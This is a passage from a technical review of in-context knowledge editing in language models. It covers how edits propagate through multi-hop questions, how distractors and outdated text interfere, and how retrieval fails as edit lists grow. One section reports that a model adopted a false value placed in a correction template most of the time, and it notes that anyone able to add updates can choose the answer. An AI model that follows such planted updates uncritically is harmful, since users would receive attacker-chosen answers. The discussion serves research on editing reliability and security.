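| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

The paper gives the largest number of distractors as two per needed fact in one place and four in another. EditCoT has a model write out its reasoning and then uses a second, specially trained model to rewrite the parts that conflict with an edit. RAE retrieves chains of linked facts from a knowledge graph. In the table, MeLLo ran on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the Qwen2.5-7B used for the other methods.

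Reason-KE addresses this problem through fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in four stages: acknowledge the new facts, decide which are relevant, apply or ignore each one, and work out the answer. The edits stay in the prompt, so the model needs training only once, but that training requires access to its weights.

Without distractors, the model trained to give only the answer did almost as well as Reason-KE, but with the most distractors it lost more than half of its accuracy. Writing out which facts matter seems to protect Reason-KE. Practice at ignoring distractors explains very little of the difference, since only 10% of the training examples contained any, and leaving those out lowered Reason-KE's score with the most distractors from 87.5% to 86.2%.

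The protection is weaker than the averages suggest. For 1,852 of the 3,000 questions, the final answer is one of the new objects in the edits, so a model can find it by copying. Reason-KE's accuracy on those questions fell only from 97.1% to 96.7%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model doesn't depend on shortcuts. But combining these figures with the overall scores shows that accuracy on the other 1,148 questions fell from about 89% to about 73%. These questions account for nearly all of the lost accuracy, and they are the better test of propagation because the model has to recall their answers from its weights.

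The comparison doesn't include an untrained model with the edits listed in its prompt, so it doesn't show how much accuracy edits made only through the prompt would lose.

### Outdated text beside the correction

Unlike an irrelevant fact, an outdated document contradicts the edit. If a company's files still name the former chief executive and someone adds a note with the new name, a model given both has to choose between the two names.

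Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this choice on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study is about precomputed memory, where a system saves the result of a model processing a document so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for every question. The saved result goes out of date when the facts change, and adding a correction beside it takes less computation than rebuilding it.

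Each test text has about 6,000 tokens of short records about invented people, projects and places. One fact in it is out of date, and a separate one-sentence update gives the current version. Each question depends on two facts, including the outdated one. Shepard kept 228 questions that the model answered correctly from a fully corrected text and wrongly from the old text. The model would therefore score 0% with no update and 100% with the corrected text.

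With one update pasted beside the old text, the model scored about 34%, and most of its wrong answers followed the old text. Inserting the update into the saved reading instead of pasting it gave almost the same result, as long as the model had processed the update with the old text in its context. Part of the failure came from having to combine two facts. On questions that needed only one fact, the best method used a single update 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the test.

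These rates are very different from those in Jeripity Venkata's tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were given a single false sentence and repeated its answer about 99% of the time. Those models are much stronger, but the conflict was also different, because the old fact was only in their weights. Shepard's texts use invented facts, so training favours neither the old fact nor the new one, and the conflict is only between two pieces of text. A real document about a well-known person might be even harder to correct, since what the model learned in training would support it.

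The wording of the correction made a large difference. Shepard compared several forms of the same correction on the 198 questions where the model had originally given the outdated value.

| Form of the update | Questions where the model used it (%) |
|---|---|
| The new value with a label, but no mention of the question | 10.6 |
| The revised fact alone | 44.4 |
| Ordinary prose that names the question | 92.9 |
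| A template that names the question and labels the new value | 92.4 |

The template repeats the user's question after the words "Query on file" and then gives the "verified current finding". Repeating the question raised use of the finding by 83 points in the original test and by about 78 points on a fresh set of texts. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller check on Qwen3-8B.

However, a named update also makes the task easier, because the model can look up the answer to the user's exact question instead of combining two facts. This mostly avoids the propagation problem rather than solving it. Someone updating who Tesla's CEO is would need to foresee the question about the CEO's citizenship and write a separate update for it, much as ChainEdit writes derived facts into the weights. Shepard suggests having the model generate the likely questions whenever an update arrives, but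 didn't test this.

In a control experiment, Shepard put a false value of the right type into the same template. The model gave that value on 87.7% of the questions, compared with 0.9% when there was no update, and it never gave the true answer. This is not very surprising, because the old document contained only the outdated value and no other text gave the model the true one. Still, it shows that the model didn't need to recognise the update as correct in order to use it.

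This tendency to follow updates is useful for in-context editing, and tests with counterfactual edits depend on it. It is also a security problem, since anyone who can add an update can choose the answer. Shepard advises rebuilding the saved reading when facts change and treating separate corrections as a stopgap.

### How the old fact returns during reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, each sentence it produces becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence that restates the old fact therefore acts like a distractor in the prompt.

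In the WWE Velocity example from Bi and colleagues, this happens at the first step. The model rejected the new name, writing that the show's creator was "Vince McMahon, not Hoshino Gen", so the rest of its reasoning was about the wrong man. An earlier answer in a conversation may interfere in a similar way, although in that case the old fact appears before the edit.

The old fact can also return after the model has found the right answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one edit makes Regina Ip chair of the Palestine Liberation Organization and another changes her occupation from politician to basketball player. When asked for the chair's occupation, PokeMQA, which splits a question into smaller ones and looks up edits for each, reached "basketball player". It then added that the chair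 "is actually Mahmoud Abbas", and the answer counted as wrong.

To measure how often edits disturb a model's plan, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 multi-hop questions before and after editing. GPT-4o-mini extracted the relations that the model used at each step, such as "chairperson" and then "occupation". An edit changes the names in a chain but should leave these relations alone. For two lists of relations with lengths n and m, the similarity is

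S = [Σᵢ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ)] / max(n, m)

where the sum runs over the steps that both lists have, and sim compares the meanings of two relations. A score of 1 means an unchanged plan. None of the four methods tested (MEMIT, MeLLo, PokeMQA and EditCoT) scored above 0.65, and accuracy fell sharply after editing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that conflict with the old knowledge makes a model lose track of how to solve the problem. The PokeMQA example fits this, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an extra step or a different wording also lowers the similarity score, and missed retrievals from the edit memory can lower accuracy even when the plan is correct.

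### Showing the model how to reason

The earliest of these repairs added reasoning to the worked examples. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put five examples in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, a "thought" that works through the chain, and an answer. They chose the examples whose questions most resembled the one being asked.

The study is useful mainly because it includes two simpler prompts. One is the plain "Imagine that" sentence, which the paper calls IKE. The other asks the model to "think step by step" but shows it no examples. Accuracy is in per cent.

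| Model and test | Plain prompt | "Think step by step" | RippleCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE-CF | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-J, MQuAKE-T | 71.8 | 66.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 26.1 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE-CF | 20.6 | 20.0 | 87.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE-T | 30.7 | 39.7 | 78.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 82.0 | 43.2 | 89.8 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons, once by almost 39 points. Examples of good reasoning raised accuracy in all six. These examples came from MQuAKE, which probably helped on the MQuAKE rows. However, examples GPT-4 wrote without seeing any from the data set worked nearly as well for GPT-J (80.8%).

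GPT-J's 67.2% with the plain prompt is hard to believe as a measure of reasoning. Cohen and colleagues found that the same kind of sentence rarely made GPT-J produce even the new fact. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as correct if the expected words appear anywhere in the output, so when the edit contains the answer, a model that repeats the edit will often be marked correct.

The examples helped stronger models less. GPT-4o scored 79.1% with "think step by step" and 87.9% with RippleCoT, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%. The paper doesn't report results with the plain prompt for these models, so it's unclear whether unguided reasoning helped or hurt them.

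### Planning before seeing the new facts

In DecKER, the method of Wang and colleagues, the model writes its plan before it sees any edit. For the question about the Palestine Liberation Organization, it writes that the chairperson is [MASK 1] and that the occupation of [MASK 1] is [MASK ANS]. It also writes what type of thing belongs in each blank.

DecKER then fills the blanks in order. It searches the edit memory for the fact closest to the current step, and accepts the match if its retrieval score is high and well above the runner-up's. If only one of these conditions holds, the language model decides whether the fact applies. If an edit applies, DecKER copies the new object into the blank without asking the model for the answer. If no edit applies, the model fills the blank from its own knowledge. The model can therefore revert to the old fact at an edited step only if retrieval fails.

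On 3,000 MQuAKE questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the full version of DecKER scored 59.0%, compared with 54.3% for RAE, 36.0% for EditCoT and 11.0% for MeLLo. It also led with Qwen2.5-14B and, except on one test where EditCoT did better, with Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o-mini, a simpler version of DecKER scored 69.7% on 300 questions and RAE scored 67.0%, a difference of only eight answers.

DecKER uses the same plan before and after an edit. This suits MQuAKE, where the chain of relations never depends on the facts. It would work less well for a question whose next step depends on the previous answer, for instance if the new head of an organisation turned out to be a company instead of a person.

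### Taking the decision away from the model

*Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Guo, Sun and colleagues, addresses a related weakness where an error at one step carries into every later step. Its method, Tree of Editing, has the model propose up to three sub-questions at each step. The method scores the results, continues from the best two, and takes the final answer from the path with the highest average score.

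The model answers each sub-question from memory, and a retriever finds the closest edit. A small separate classifier, which the paper calls an observer, then labels the answer and the edit as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. The method keeps the model's answer only if "unrelated" is the most probable label, and otherwise uses the edit.

With the tree, Llama-3-8B scored 53.1% on MQuAKE, compared with 35.4% with EditCoT and 30.4% with MeLLo. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 38.9% with the tree and 36.6% with the next-best method. GPT-4o scored 60.8% with the tree, 58.7% with RAE and 45.3% with MeLLo.

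The observer contributes at least as much to accuracy as the tree. When Guo and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge the conflicts instead of the observer, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 38.1%. When they kept the observer but used only a single path, accuracy was 42.0%. The first result fits the idea that a model is a poor judge of whether to overrule its own memory, though Llama-3-8B may also just be worse at comparing sentences than a classifier trained to do so. When GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answers, it did nearly as well as the observer but took about 17 times as long. On one processor, the whole method takes two to three times as long as the simpler chain methods.

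### Training on reasoning traces

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train the model to reason from edits in general, so that new edits need no further training. They first train it to imitate reasoning that another language model wrote for about 3,000 questions. They then add about 10,000 more generated examples and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. When a question arrives, a retriever supplies the most similar edit.

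On MQuAKE with Llama-3-8B, this method, CoT2Edit, scored 92.0% on the paper's measure of multi-hop inference, compared with 65.4% for IKE and 78.7% for EditCoT. Its training data included 2,000 MQuAKE entries, so this test was close to what it was trained on. On CounterFact, its accuracy on reworded questions was 89.5%, compared with 74.3% for IKE. It did worse on specificity on zsRE, scoring 73.1%, while IKE and EditCoT both scored 100%.

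Without the training, the same procedure had an edit success of 55.1% on CounterFact, compared with 90.4% for IKE. On Qwen3-14B, the figures were 61.7% and 84.4%. For these models, reasoning over an edit without the training worked worse than ordinary worked examples, though the prompts differ in more than the reasoning.

### Does reasoning help or hurt?

The next table compares each repair with a prompted baseline on MQuAKE, in per cent.

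| Repair | Model | Baseline | Baseline score | Score with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RippleCoT | GPT-J | Plain prompt | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| RippleCoT | GPT-4o | "Think step by step" | 79.1 | 87.9 |
| DecKER | Llama-3.1-8B | MeLLo | 11.0 | 59.0 |
| Tree of Editing | Llama-3-8B | MeLLo | 30.4 | 53.1 |
| CoT2Edit | Llama-3-8B | IKE | 65.4 | 92.0 |

The gains can't be ranked. MeLLo scored 11.0% in one study and 30.4% in another on very similar Llama models, which suggests the set-up affects the score about as much as some of the repairs do. Neither DecKER nor the Tree of Editing was compared with a plain-prompt edit, so part of their lead may only reflect how badly MeLLo works on small models.

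Unguided reasoning is unreliable on small models. It gives the model a chance to work out a consequence of the edit, but also several chances to restate the old fact. Reasoning helped much more reliably when examples or training showed the model how to use an edit, or when the procedure kept the model from contradicting it. Reason-KE's results are consistent with this, since training a model to write out its reasoning more than doubled its accuracy when there were many distractors.

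It's much less clear how this applies to current reasoning models, which have had far more training in checking their own steps. The newest model in these comparisons of repairs is Qwen3-14B, from 2025, and the commercial models date from 2024 or earlier. In Ren and colleagues' tests with retrieved edits, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B carried edits through to their consequences about as well as the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, so training in long reasoning gave no visible advantage. But results from a model that small are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which might notice more often when an old fact returns, or might reason their way back to it.

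## What happens when many edits must be held at once?

Accuracy falls when a model must handle many edits at once, especially on questions that depend on several of them. An operator with a long list of edits can put the whole list in every prompt, or keep it in an edit memory and add only a few entries to each prompt. Including the whole list makes the model less likely to use the right edit, especially if the list also contains older versions of the same fact. An edit memory keeps the prompt short, but the software may fetch the wrong entry. A recent retrieval system with 1,000 stored edits correctly answered at least 95% of questions about a single edited fact. On questions that combined four edits, the strongest method in a 2025 comparison got about 41% right.

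### Every edit in the prompt

Short facts take up little room. *InComeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 CounterFact edits that came to about 12,000 tokens, which most current models can read at once. Worked examples need far more space. Youssef and colleagues measured about 959 tokens for an IKE prompt with one edit, so 1,000 edits, each with its own 32 examples, would need nearly a million tokens.

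Processing the list is also much faster than editing the weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, 100 edits took 1.1 seconds in a prompt and 619 seconds with MEMIT. But the model has to process the list again for every question unless the software saves the result, and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the length of the text.

Accuracy falls long before the edits fill the context window. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, once with only the edits each question needs and once with 100 edits in the prompt. Scores are percentages.

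| Edits the question needs | Unedited model | Only those edits in the prompt | 100 edits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 76.9 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 44.8 |

The unedited model's scores are suspiciously high, given that it hasn't seen the edits that change the right answers. The scoring probably gives credit for partial matches. If we subtract the unedited scores, the improvement from the edits was 63% to 80% smaller with the larger list. A hundred short facts are only about 1,200 tokens, so the length of the text is very unlikely to be the cause of this drop.

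Adding more edits to the prompt can reduce accuracy on the facts' consequences more than on the facts themselves. On a set of false facts from Wikidata, the larger list lowered edit success from 90.2% to 85.3% and propagation from 67.0% to 51.7%. On an extended version of zsRE, however, neither score fell by more than two points.

### Older versions of the same fact

If Tesla changes its chief executive three times, a list that only grows will contain three names for the same post. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material makes later material harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for it in *Unable to Forget*. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", in random order, and then asked for the latest value in each.

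Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, so each tenfold increase in updates lowered it by about the same amount. It also fell when Wang and Sun held input length constant. In most errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and telling it to forget those values helped only slightly.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test on 39 models, which compared recall of the latest value with recall of the first. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values per category, but fell to 25% with 300. Knowledge editing needs the model to recall the latest value better than the first, because the latest value is the one it should use.

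Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.5 found the latest values nearly as well as the first ones, while OpenAI's o1 had the top score on first values but ranked 35th on the latest. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size didn't significantly predict success on the latest ones. Wang and Sun had found, in a smaller sample, that larger models did better on the latest values too. Most edit lists would contain far fewer than 300 versions of a fact, and the average model did well with three.

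Strong models can now pass the simple form of this test. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 256 old values of one variable in the prompt and allowed brief reasoning. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

Models still made many errors on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its answers hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly. These logs, which resemble the records of a busy organisation, are harder than a list of corrected facts because many entries move items between slots without stating what each slot now holds.

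### Why the latest value loses

When a model answers with an old value, the current one can often still be read from its internal activations. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. On questions where the model had answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With randomly reassigned labels, the averages in the two models they studied were between 3.2% and 6.4%.

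They trace the error to attention. Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values, the share going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in its failures than in its correct answers. This is only a correlation, but they also tested for a causal effect in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of such errors on new examples, while removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected 8.7%.

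A one-layer model shows how many weak competitors can beat one strong candidate. Let s_c be the attention score of the current value, sⱼ the score of old value j, and T a temperature that controls how sharply attention favours high scores. If the model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, then

P(current) / P(any old value) = exp(s_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the current value is four times as likely as any single old one. The model then picks the current value 80% of the time when there is one old value, 50% when there are four, and 25% when there are twelve, even though the current value's score stays the same. Real models have many layers and can give the current value a much larger lead, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

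Guo and colleagues corrected many of these errors by shifting the model's attention towards the current value. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%, while restating the current value just before the question raised it to 65.4%. On Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, restating the value worked better than shifting attention. Both methods require software that has already identified the current value.

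Software with that knowledge can usually just delete the old entry. Each edit has a subject and a relation, so a new edit for "Tesla, CEO" can replace the previous one. This would be wrong for relations that allow several objects, such as "sibling", and it doesn't help when the old versions are in a conversation or document that the operator can't change.

### How MeLLo looks up edits

An edit memory keeps most of the list out of the prompt. For a multi-hop question, though, the software can't always tell from the question which edits matter. A question about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband holds citizenship doesn't name the husband or the country. MeLLo therefore looks up edits one sub-question at a time. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one stored edit makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada:

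1. The model writes a first sub-question, "Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse?", and answers from memory that it is Jared Kushner.
2. A retriever finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the sub-question, which says that David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron.
3. The model judges that this edit doesn't contradict its answer, so it keeps "Jared Kushner".
4. It asks for Kushner's citizenship and answers "United States". The retriever returns the edit about Canada, which contradicts that answer, so the model changes it to "Canada".
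5. It asks for the capital of Canada and answers "Ottawa". The closest edit makes Seattle the capital of the United States, which is irrelevant, so "Ottawa" is the final answer.

The prompt teaches this routine with four worked examples. The retriever always returns an edit, even when none applies, so the model has to reject irrelevant edits as well as accept relevant ones.

The next table shows the results as Zhong and colleagues pool the edits from more questions. The first four rows give multi-hop accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the share of questions for which the retriever found every edit needed.

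| Method | 1 question's edits | 100 questions' | 1,000 questions' | 3,000 questions' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 11.7 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| All edits found, GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 |

Most of MeLLo's drop in accuracy comes with the edits for the first hundred questions, after which accuracy falls more slowly. Real updates, where each question depends on just one edit, were easier. With the edits for all 1,868 questions in memory, GPT-3.5 still scored 85.5%, down from 91.1%.

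### Failing to find an edit and failing to use it

A wrong answer can mean that the retriever missed an edit or that the model didn't use what it received. Zhong and colleagues report that MeLLo answered 73.1% of questions correctly when it had found every edit. That figure doesn't fit their table, because if the retriever found all the edits for 88.1% of questions and the model got 73.1% of those right, accuracy would be at least 64%, not 52.1%. They corrected the test set in September 2024, and the 73.1% may be left over from the earlier version.

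The table implies that when MeLLo retrieved all the edits a question needed, it answered correctly at most 59% of the time with one question's edits in memory (52.1 divided by 88.1) and at most 52% with all of them. As the memory grew, the retrieval rate fell by about a third, and this upper limit fell by about an eighth. Worse retrieval therefore accounts for most of the decline in accuracy, but MeLLo would still get many questions wrong with perfect retrieval.

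Errors multiply along a chain. Suppose the software finds the right edit 95% of the time and the model follows it 90% of the time. One edited step then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and three edited steps with probability

(0.95 × 0.90)³ ≈ 0.63

This assumes that failures are independent and that the model makes no other mistakes. In practice, some questions are hard at every step, and an error at one step makes the next search look for the wrong subject. With these numbers, perfect retrieval would raise the result to 73%, while perfect compliance would raise it to 86%, so improving compliance, the weaker part, has more potential benefit.

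Bi and colleagues tested their version of IKE with one question's edits and then with the full memory, and their results show how far accuracy can fall. The last two columns show MeLLo on the full memory, with and without DeCK, their contrastive decoding method. MQuAKE-2002 is a cleaned subset of MQuAKE-3K, and every question in the hard set needs four edits.

| Model and test | IKE, one question's edits | IKE, full memory | MeLLo, full memory | MeLLo with DeCK, full memory |
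|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MQuAKE-3K | 85.4 | 20.7 | 32.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, MQuAKE-2002 | 85.1 | 20.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, hard set | 88.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, MQuAKE-3K | 63.8 | 19.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, MQuAKE-2002 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, hard set | 55.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

The chance that every edit takes effect shrinks with each added edit, which can account for the collapse on the hard set without a separate cause. If each edit took effect 40% of the time, independently of the others, accuracy would be about 19% on MQuAKE-2002, which mixes questions with one to four edits, and 2.6% on questions with four edits. IKE's actual scores on Llama-2-7B were 20.6% and 2.3%.

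DeCK helps separate the two kinds of failure, because it makes the model more likely to follow an edit in the prompt but can't supply a missing one. It improved MeLLo on Llama-2-7B by 10.5 points on MQuAKE-3K and 5.0 on MQuAKE-2002, so some of MeLLo's failures came from edits that were in the prompt but that the model didn't follow. With the full memory, DeCK changed IKE's scores on the same two datasets by less than two points. DeCK had raised IKE's accuracy considerably when the prompt contained the right edits, so IKE's failures on the full memory are probably mostly retrieval failures.

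### Wrong answers in the answer key

Pooling edits can also make the expected answers wrong. Suppose one question comes with an edit that moves London to Australia, while the expected answer to another depends on London being in Europe. Both expected answers are right when each question is tested with only its own edits. When the edits are pooled, a system that correctly applies the London edit to the second question is marked wrong.

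*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that this happens to 998 of the 3,000 answers in MQuAKE-3K. A system that applied every stored edit perfectly would therefore score only about 67%. Removing the 998 faulty cases produced MQuAKE-2002.

IKE scored practically the same on the cleaned questions, MQuAKE-2002, as on MQuAKE-3K, so these errors don't explain its collapse. The errors do affect comparisons between methods, because MeLLo on Llama-2-7B scored 8 points higher on MQuAKE-2002. Zhong and colleagues corrected their 3,000 questions in 2024, so two papers that report full-memory results on "MQuAKE-3K" may have used different answer keys.

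### Edits that a question skips

Retrieval can fail because the model splits the question into the wrong steps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025). Suppose an edit changes the president of the United States and the question asks where the First Lady was born. If the model first asks "Who is the First Lady?", it can answer in one step without asking about the president. The steps can also be too small. When an edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, one system asked which state Los Angeles is in, and so missed the edit.

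The IRAKE method searches the memory of edits before it splits the question into steps. It fetches the three edits closest to the whole question, and the model picks the most helpful one. IRAKE then gives the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which continent is Los Angeles located in?", to show how small the next step should be. It leaves out the new fact at this stage because a false statement might disrupt the model's planning. It also shows how the model solved a similar question, taken from a library of 500 cases. If the guided steps lead to an answer without using any further edit, IRAKE goes back and tries again without the guidance.

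The table gives accuracy in per cent on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | MQuAKE-2002, one question's edits | 100 questions' | All | Hard set, one question's edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6 | 21.3 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepEdit | 40.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| PokeMQA | 48.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| IRAKE | 65.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 40.8 |

PokeMQA is the fairest comparison because IRAKE uses its retriever, so IRAKE's 18-point lead on the full MQuAKE-2002 memory comes mainly from how it splits questions. When Liu and colleagues removed the guidance from edits, accuracy fell to 42.1%. Without the solved cases, it was 51.6%. This second result matters because the solved cases came from MQuAKE's own training data and wouldn't exist for a new application.

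Some of IRAKE's right answers came from the wrong steps: only 44.8% of its answers on the full memory followed exactly the expected chain, about 10 points below its accuracy. IRAKE also took 14.6 seconds per question, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA. MeLLo's 14.3% here is far below the 40.8% that Bi and colleagues got with the older Llama-2-7B on the same questions, another sign that its score depends heavily on the set-up.

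### Compressing the list

Li and colleagues built InComeS to keep every edit available without making the prompt longer. The model processes each edit separately and stores it in the internal vectors of one extra token. Added attention modules then let each word of a question draw on the stored edits, or on an empty entry when none applies. Because the model never processes the edits as one text, its context window doesn't limit how many it can store. But the model needs further training, so InComeS can't be used on a model offered only as a service.

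With 100 edits, InComeS on Qwen2.5-7B beat the plain list on MQuAKE, but only by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Its scores were still 11 to 29 points lower than when it was given only the edits each question needs. On the extended zsRE, it recalled far more of the edited facts than the plain list (91.3% against 71.6%) but got fewer of their consequences right (61.2% against 64.6%). It also did worse than the plain list on consequences in the Wikidata set. Compression seems to help the model find a fact but not reason from it.

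### Filtering the list

LightEdit (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026, *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*) stores edits as text and filters them twice. A retriever finds the five closest entries, and a small classifier then selects those relevant to the question. If none are relevant, the model gets only the question, as in CLICKER. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the selected edits to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, much as DeCK does.

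The next table shows results, in per cent, on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits, alongside those of AlphaEdit, the best pure weight-editing method in the comparison.

| Test | LightEdit: edit success | Generality | Specificity | AlphaEdit: edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 57.3 | 37.9 |
| CounterFact | 99.7 | 81.4 | 97.8 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 53.3 |
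| RippleEdits version | 98.5 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 48.2 | 28.6 |

Specificity depends mainly on the classifier. Removing it lowered specificity on zsRE from 99.7% to 46.1%. Removing the step that suppresses the old answer left specificity unchanged but lowered edit success to 89.8%.

A thousand edits are therefore manageable when each question needs only one. Jung and colleagues didn't test questions that combine edits. If each step of a four-edit question succeeded 95.4% of the time, 83% of the answers would be right. IRAKE's 40.8% on the hard set corresponds to about 80% per step. The tests and retrievers differ, but the gap suggests that turning a complex question into the right look-ups is harder than searching a long list for a fact that the question names.

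### Many edits in the weights

Weight editing also becomes less accurate on multi-hop questions as edits accumulate. When the edits for 3,000 questions were applied together instead of the edits for one question at a time, MEMIT on GPT-J lost 54% of its multi-hop accuracy and MeLLo lost 63%. MeLLo remained more accurate only because it started much higher.

Plain fine-tuning came closer to prompting than the specialised weight edits did. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with 100 edits. On MQuAKE questions with two, three and four edits, fine-tuning scored 50.3%, 49.0% and 50.4%, while a plain list of the edits in the prompt scored 53.5%, 50.5% and 44.8%, so fine-tuning did better on the four-edit questions. Prompting kept a clearer lead in propagation, with 51.7% against 43.1% on the Wikidata set and 64.6% against 46.4% on the extended zsRE. Most of prompting's advantage on multi-hop questions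 can therefore disappear when the model has to pick the relevant edits from a long list.

Jung and colleagues also found that accumulated weight edits damaged Llama-3-8B's general abilities. AlphaEdit lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, from 68.1% to 36.6%, and its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 51.8% to 4.0%. LightEdit left both scores almost unchanged.

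A third test, ANLI, measures whether a model can tell if a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. It matters more for in-context editing because MeLLo relies on the same kind of judgement when it prompts the model to check whether a retrieved edit contradicts its answer. Guessing would get about a third of the ANLI questions right. The unedited model scored 46.6%. After editing, AlphaEdit scored 32.5%, ROME 33.3% and MEMIT 35.2%, all close to chance.

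This kind of damage could explain why retrieved facts helped much less in Ren and colleagues' tests after AlphaEdit had written many edits into the weights. It also makes it risky to write old edits into the weights and keep only new ones in the prompt, because a model that can no longer judge evidence may not be able to use the new edits either.
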